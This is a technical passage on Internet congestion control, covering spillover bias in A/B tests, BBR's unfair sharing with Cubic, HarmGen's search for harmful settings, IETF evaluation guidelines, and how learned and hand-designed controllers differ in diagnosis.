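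Suppose ten flows share a 10-gigabit link equally, and one switches to a controller that gets 2.5 times as much as each of the others. That flow gets 2.17 gigabits per second and the others get 0.87 each. An A/B test would measure the difference between them, a gain of 1.3 gigabits per second. Each of the other nine flows loses 0.13, which is the spillover. If all ten switch, each gets 1 gigabit per second again, so the total effect is zero.

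Spang and colleagues found much the same with BBR and Cubic on a real 10-gigabit link. In their A/B tests, one controller appeared to give 150% more throughput when a few flows used it and 75% less when most did, but throughput was the same whether all ten flows used BBR or all ten used Cubic. A small trial of either controller among flows using the other would have favoured the one being tested.

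In another experiment, some applications opened two connections instead of one. They got 100% more throughput than the rest, whatever their share of the applications, and retransmissions did not differ between the groups. When every application used two connections, throughput did not increase and retransmissions rose by 200%. Flows that used *pacing*, which spaces packets out evenly, got 50% less throughput than unpaced ones in every A/B test. When all flows used it, throughput was unchanged and retransmissions fell sharply. A version can therefore do well in an A/B test by taking bandwidth from the other group, while one that would help everyone does badly.

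The bias also appears at commercial scale. During the pandemic, Netflix capped its video bitrates to relieve congested networks, but an A/B test on a congested network suggested that the cap made congestion slightly worse. Spang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Netflix, found two similar 100-gigabit links to the same Internet provider, both congested every evening. For five days they applied the cap to 95% of the traffic on one link and 5% on the other, covering about 14 million viewing sessions.

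| Measure | Capped against uncapped on the same link | Mostly capped link against mostly uncapped link | Uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower | 12% higher | 16% higher |
| Minimum RTT | 5% and 12% longer | 24% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Time for a video to start | No significant fall | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |

The first column shows the results an ordinary A/B test would give, which have the wrong sign for throughput and RTT. Capping freed capacity, but uncapped sessions on the same link also benefited, so comparing sessions within a link hid the improvement. The total effect in the next column is approximate because neither link was entirely capped or uncapped. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because only two of Netflix's thousands of such links were suitable.

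This bias can become part of a learned controller's objective. A company that tries several versions and keeps the winner of each A/B test is optimising a second time, with the test result as the reward. If the two groups share congested links, a version can win by taking bandwidth from the other group, even if it was not rewarded for this in training.

The size of the bias for Teams or Facebook depends on how often traffic from the two groups shares a bottleneck. Two randomly chosen callers rarely share a home connection, so the bias may be small for most home calls. It could be larger in an office full of Teams users, or on a provider's congested link in the evening. Even where the bias is negligible, the test doesn't measure the effect on the caller's flatmate, who may not use the service.

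Spang and colleagues propose two more practical designs. A company can measure both groups at each stage of a gradual rollout and check whether the old version's results change as its share shrinks. Or it can run *switchback* experiments, which move nearly all of a network's traffic back and forth between versions and compare the periods. In simulations based on the Netflix data, both designs substantially reduced the bias.

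These designs still measure only the company's own traffic, but users who keep the old version can partly stand in for outsiders. If their calls get worse as more of their neighbours receive the new version, outsiders' traffic on the same links is probably getting worse too. This works only where enough of the company's users share a bottleneck for the change to show.

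## BBR, a hand-designed controller whose unfairness emerged after deployment

Google engineers designed BBR by hand, with no reward or training, and released it in 2016. It soon carried YouTube's traffic, which made up about 11% of Internet traffic in the United States. Outside researchers then found that BBR could take far more than its fair share of a link when competing with Cubic flows. BBR is a useful comparison for learned controllers because it shows how much unfairness can arise without learning.

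### How BBR decides what to send

In their specification, Cardwell and colleagues say a BBR flow should get all the throughput available to it, or approximately its fair share, while keeping queues short and losses low. To do this, BBR estimates the path's bandwidth and base RTT.

The first version, BBRv1, estimates bandwidth in cycles of eight round trips. It sends 25% above its current estimate for one round trip, 25% below it for the next, to drain any queue that built up, and at the estimate for the other six. The highest delivery rate in the cycle becomes the new estimate. If a lone flow on a 100 Mbps link has an estimate of 80 Mbps, it sends at 100 Mbps, the data arrives at that rate, and the estimate rises to 100. When it then sends at 125 Mbps, the data still arrives at 100, so the estimate stays there.

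BBRv1 uses the lowest RTT it has measured as the base RTT. If ten seconds pass without a lower one, it cuts its data in the network to four packets for at least 200 milliseconds and measures again. This should remove its own packets from the queue.

BBR also limits its unacknowledged data to twice the product of the two estimates. Google's engineers added this *in-flight cap* as a safety measure for networks that delay acknowledgements or deliver them in batches. A lone flow with correct estimates has about one BDP in flight, so it rarely reaches the cap.

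### Why the cap sets BBR's share

*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee et al., 2019) showed that this safety measure determines how much of a link BBR takes from Cubic or Reno.

Suppose a BBRv1 flow at 20 Mbps and a Cubic flow at 80 Mbps fill a 100 Mbps link. When BBRv1 tries 25 Mbps, the buffer overflows and both flows lose packets. Cubic cuts its window, but BBRv1 ignores the loss and raises its bandwidth estimate because more of its data got through than before. This repeats in later cycles, so BBRv1 keeps gaining bandwidth until it reaches its cap on data in flight.

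Let $p$ be the Cubic flows' combined share of the link, $c$ the capacity in packets per second, and $q$ the number of packets in a full, deep buffer. BBR's bandwidth estimate is then $(1-p)c$. When BBR drains its own packets to measure the base RTT, the $pq$ packets from Cubic are still in the queue and take $pq/c$ seconds to pass. In a deep buffer that wait is much longer than the path's own delay, so BBR's estimate of the base RTT is about $pq/c$. The cap is therefore

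$$2 \times (1-p)c \times \frac{pq}{c} = 2p(1-p)q.$$

BBR's packets fill a fraction $1-p$ of the buffer. BBR stops gaining when that amount reaches the cap:

$$(1-p)q = 2p(1-p)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

One BBR flow takes about half the link whether it competes with one Cubic flow or sixteen. BBR's measurements depend only on the Cubic flows' combined queue, so the number of Cubic flows does not enter the calculation.

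Ware and colleagues tested this explanation by doubling the cap. BBR's share rose to about 75%, as the model predicts.

A fuller version of the model includes the path's own delay and the number of BBR flows, $N$. For a buffer of $X$ BDP,

$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2X} - \frac{4N}{q}.$$

On a 10 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds, a 32 BDP buffer holds about 1,067 packets. With one BBR flow, $p$ is 0.48, so BBR gets 52% of the link while it is sending normally. But for about 1.5 seconds in every ten, it nearly stops sending so that it can measure the base RTT, and most of that time is spent waiting for the queue to drain. This lowers its average share to 44%. When Ware and colleagues ran one BBR flow against 16 Cubic flows on this link, BBR took about 40%, while an equal share would have been 6%. Across their experiments, the model's median error was 5% against Cubic and 8% against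 Reno.

The same formula implies that BBR flows can also get less than their fair share. With ten BBR flows and one Cubic flow on that link, the BBR flows would get 47% between them, or less than 5% each, and the Cubic flow would get the rest.

With a 1 BDP buffer, the formula gives a $p$ just below zero, so BBR takes everything. The link and the buffer together hold 2 BDP, and BBR's cap lets it fill both. The model mainly covers the deep buffers common in home routers, but this prediction fits what other researchers had already observed in shallow ones.

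### From Google's first tests to BBRv3

In a slide deck of the same title, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) show a test that Google had presented in 2016. One BBR flow shared a 10 Mbps link with one Cubic flow, with a 32 BDP buffer, and BBR got 40% of the bandwidth, less than an equal share. With only one competitor, a controller that always takes about 40% looks much like one that shares equally. Adding more Cubic flows would have revealed the difference before release, with little extra work.

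The length of the test also mattered. In very deep buffers, BBR can take minutes to reach its final share against Cubic, so a four-minute average partly reflects the period before it reaches that share.

Researchers outside Google ran the missing fairness tests after BBR was deployed. In 2017, Hock, Bless and Zitterbart found that two BBR flows starved two Cubic flows in a shallow buffer. A year later, Scholz and colleagues tested up to ten flows of each kind in a deep buffer and found that the BBR flows together always took at least 35% of the bandwidth. Google released BBRv2 in 2019. Early presentations suggested that it would mainly fix the starvation in shallow buffers, and did not mention the fixed share in deep ones.

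BBRv2 extended BBR to respond to packet loss and routers' congestion marks, and BBRv3 added bug fixes and tuning. An IETF summary (2024) lists BBRv1 and BBRv2 as obsolete. By 2025, all Google sites used BBRv3, and Google planned to replace BBRv1 with it in the Linux kernel.

BBRv3 limits the ratchet that let BBRv1 take bandwidth from Cubic. If more than 2% of packets are lost in a round trip while it tests a higher rate, it records the amount of data in flight as a limit, and later tries to leave 15% of that amount free for other traffic. To measure the base RTT, it cuts its data in flight to half the estimated BDP instead of to four packets. But the default cap on data in flight is still twice the estimated BDP, and BBRv3 doesn't estimate how many flows it competes with. *BBR’s Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) presents the 2019 model as an explanation of BBRv1, and the model's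 exact bandwidth shares should not be applied to BBRv3.

Correcting the RTT estimate would let Cubic starve BBR. In the 32 BDP example, a full buffer makes the actual RTT 33 times the base RTT. If BBR used the true base RTT, its cap would limit it to 2/33 of its estimated bandwidth. Its next bandwidth estimate would then be lower, which would lower the cap again, and Cubic would take the bandwidth BBR gave up. The specification by Cardwell and colleagues therefore accepts the inflated estimate. When BBR shares a link with Reno or Cubic flows, the measured minimum is meant to allow full throughput, even if it exceeds the path's own delay.

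BBRv3 is not yet a published standard, and in July 2026 the IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* page still listed it as a working draft. The group adopted the draft in October 2024, aiming to publish it as experimental. Ware and colleagues (2026) describe better coexistence with Cubic as a requirement for standardisation. The slides they cite, *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2025), are less strict, listing "coexistence with Reno and Cubic" under a "proposed bar for publication" with no figure for how much coexistence is enough. Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026) repeat the proposal in a later deck of the same title, and argue for publishing a good draft in reasonable time rather than revising BBR indefinitely.

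The editors would ideally like data from several large deployments before settling any significant change to the algorithm. Such data can reveal problems that a testbed misses, but a company's trials on its own users can also mislead, as the Netflix A/B test did.

### Searching for the harm that BBR does

The 2026 study by Ware and colleagues automates the kind of testing that outsiders did by hand for BBRv1. It uses relative harm as its score, because a search for low values of Jain's index would not distinguish harm to Cubic from harm to BBR.

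The HarmGen tool uses a genetic algorithm to find the settings in which one controller harms another most. Each candidate is a set of five numbers: the bandwidth, base RTT, buffer size, and number of flows running each of the two controllers. HarmGen starts with 60 random candidates and runs each one on an emulated link for three minutes, with and without the competing controller. It keeps the 30 most harmful candidates and pairs them at random.

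HarmGen blends some of each pair's numbers to produce two new candidates. For example, parents with 50 and 200 Mbps might produce candidates with 80 and 170. It also gives some new candidates random values so that the search does not get stuck in one region. It then tests the new candidates and repeats the process until it reaches its limit of 300 experiments.

Ware and colleagues compared HarmGen with a sweep of 3,500 regularly spaced settings, using Reno and Westwood, another hand-designed controller, because harmful settings for that pair are rare and hard to find. They describe the harm HarmGen found as similar to the sweep's, which is somewhat generous, because HarmGen's values were a median of 27.9% lower across the 100 most harmful settings from each method. HarmGen did better at finding the single worst case, coming close to the sweep's maximum after 200 experiments and exceeding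 it when given 500. Random search did much worse than HarmGen when both had a budget of 300 experiments. HarmGen can therefore check whether a serious problem exists with relatively few experiments, but it is less good at listing all of them.

The highest relative harm HarmGen found for BBR was 0.81. By the formula for long flows, relative harm can exceed 0.8 only when one flow competes with five, the largest number in the search. At 0.81, the five flows together kept about 2% of the bandwidth they had without the BBR flow. The highest value for Prague, a hand-designed controller that works with special router queues, was 0.26.

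The comparison of BBRv1 with BBRv3 used a different tool, Mahak, which tests about 4% of the possible settings and predicts the results for the rest. In the region where BBRv1 did the most harm to Cubic, around 25 Mbps and 10 milliseconds, the predicted harm from BBRv3 was 81% lower. In one experiment at 25 Mbps with a very small buffer, a single BBRv1 flow did harm of 0.68 to five Cubic flows, compared with 0.09 for BBRv3. BBRv3 probably did less harm because it responds to loss. But on fast links with long RTTs, the two versions did about the same harm.

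Short BBRv3 flows also delayed a competing Cubic flow's recovery about as much as short BBRv1 flows did. The researchers let a Cubic flow settle on a 175 Mbps link and then added four BBR flows for ten seconds. After those flows ended, the Cubic flow took far longer to regain its speed than it did after four short Cubic flows. Tests that use only long flows would not reveal this damage, even though most Internet flows are short.

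Stopping a test too early can also hide harm. One Cubic flow competed with two BBRv3 flows on a 200 Mbps link with an RTT of 160 milliseconds and a 0.75 BDP buffer. Cubic averaged 22.7 Mbps over the full three minutes, but only 4.2 Mbps once the rates had settled. An equal share would have been 67 Mbps. Many evaluations of new controllers last a minute or less. The Sussex group also found that BBRv3 dominated Cubic in small buffers.

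### The IETF's guidelines and the choice of standard

The IETF's 2025 guidelines for new congestion controllers, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, cover many of the conditions in which BBR and the learned controllers failed. Besides testing a new controller against standard ones, evaluators must check whether it can starve other flows and consider how short and long flows affect each other. They must also test sudden changes in the path, and should test a significant change in the minimum delay. Such tests would have exposed Astraea's collapse when the base RTT rose and Orca's domination of Cubic in small buffers.

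BBRv1 failed one of the criteria outright. When several BBRv1 flows shared a link with a buffer smaller than about 1.5 BDP, they caused sustained packet loss. This happened even without Cubic traffic, so Google could have found the fault by running several BBRv1 flows through a small buffer.

But the guidelines have limited force. They set almost no numerical thresholds, and they apply only to designers who want the IETF to publish their controller. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that publication does not control deployment. A 2008 research paper described Cubic, which was widely used long before it became a proposed standard in 2023, and BBR spread without becoming a proposed standard. The guidelines advise against making controllers that are still at the experimental stage the default, and recommend using them only where operators actively measure them and can switch them off.

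The guidelines are meant to limit harm and do not require equal shares. Equal sharing is easy to check and does not depend on which controller came first. But it is defined per flow rather than per person, so an application can double the share it is entitled to by opening a second connection.

A harm limit also has a problem, because it accepts whatever damage existing controllers already do. Cubic fills deep buffers, so a new controller that does the same would pass, even though the guidelines list long queues as a fault to avoid. Ware and colleagues acknowledge this bias toward the status quo in their measure for short flows, which uses the harm Cubic does to itself as the baseline. For long flows, they still use equal shares as the reference point.

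A new controller can also cause more of one kind of harm than Cubic and less of another. Suppose it leaves a Cubic download 40 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link, where a second Cubic flow would leave it 50. Its throughput harm is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Cubic. But when it shares the link with only a video call, it raises the call's RTT from 100 to 200 milliseconds, where Cubic would raise it to 500. Its latency harm is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for Cubic. The guidelines leave the community to weigh one against the other. A designer training a controller on harm would have to choose the weights, as the designers of Aurora and Astraea did for their controllers.

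### Whether competition between controllers still matters

All of these tests make long flows compete in one queue. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, argue that such competition is now rare on the Internet, and that controllers seldom determine how much bandwidth each flow gets. If they are right, much of the unfairness measured in testbeds has little practical effect.

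Two controllers compete only if their flows share a queue at a bottleneck and last long enough to adjust to each other. Internet providers usually enlarge the links between networks before they fill up, and many limit each customer to the speed they pay for. Cellular networks give each user a separate queue. Competition is therefore possible mainly on the customer's own access link. But most flows are too short for the controller to matter, and most bytes belong to video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streamed video games use no more than 20 to 30 Mbps, less than many home connections provide.

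Brown and colleagues looked for signs of competition in 9,894 speed tests from the M-Lab project, dated June 2023. They discarded 5,761 that had too few measurements. Of the remaining 4,133, they classified 4,008 as limited by the application or the receiver and 90 as cellular, which left 35 tests that could have involved competition. Most of those showed few large changes in speed.

This is weak evidence that competition is rare. The researchers counted a test as application-limited if the sender ran out of data at any point, however briefly. Speed tests are meant to send as fast as possible, so a rule that excludes 97% of them is probably too broad. People may also run speed tests when nobody else is using the connection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot settle the question. They propose sending probe flows that use Nimbus, which varies its rate and checks whether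 other traffic responds, but they tried this only on an emulated link.

The Netflix experiment is partial evidence for the other side, because capping the bitrate of most of the video on a congested link also sped up the uncapped sessions. But the experiment did not change the congestion controller, so it does not show how much the choice of controller would have mattered.

Brown and colleagues also accept that flows still compete in some places. A large software update can compete with another download on the same home connection, because providers usually separate customers' traffic but not the flows within a household. They leave open what happens on very slow links in rural areas and poorer countries. A controller that starves competing flows could therefore do little harm on average but serious harm to a few people, likely those with the slowest connections.

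Brown and colleagues conclude that if flows rarely compete, designers should worry less about fairness and more about links whose bandwidth varies. Rare competition would excuse Aurora's missing fairness term, but not a controller's failure to use an empty link. In the Sussex tests, the learned controllers Orca, Sage and Astraea handled changing links worse than Cubic and BBRv3 did.

### What BBR implies about blaming learning

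BBR can starve competing flows even though engineers wrote all its rules, so this behavior does not require training. A learned controller taking most of a link from Cubic is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the reward or the training was the cause. BBR has a similar gap between what its designers wanted and what its rules respond to, since its goals include an approximately fair share but nothing in BBRv1 estimates one. Google's published test with a single Cubic flow was too narrow to expose the gap, like the single-flow tests of Aurora and Orca.

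Learning may still add risk. BBR is only one controller, and researchers have studied it so closely partly because of its faults, so it can't be used to estimate how often hand-designed controllers are unfair compared with learned ones. Optimisation can also make the effects of a flawed objective worse. BBRv1 takes a fixed share of the bandwidth in deep buffers because a constant in its code happens to limit it. A reward like Aurora's rises with the bandwidth a flow takes, so further training would tend to remove any such accidental limit.

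Hand-designed and learned controllers differ most clearly in how their flaws can be diagnosed and repaired. Ware and colleagues could derive BBR's share from its published rules in a few lines, then confirm the cause by changing one constant. For Orca and Sage, the Sussex group could offer only plausible interpretations of what the neural networks were doing. Agarwal and colleagues recovered Astraea's rule by querying its network, so a learned controller is not always opaque, but the recovered rule did not provide a constant that someone could edit. A designer would have to retrain the controller and retest it in all conditions, since the new version might behave differently where the old one worked.

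Although BBR's rules were readable, Google needed years and two major revisions to reduce its harm to Cubic, and the problem remains on fast, long paths. Outsiders could help because BBR's code was public and they could run it on their own links. Duke and Fairhurst note that many widely used controllers for real-time traffic, such as video calls, lack complete public specifications. If a company deploys a learned controller without releasing it, outside researchers cannot subject it to the experiment that explained BBR's behavior.
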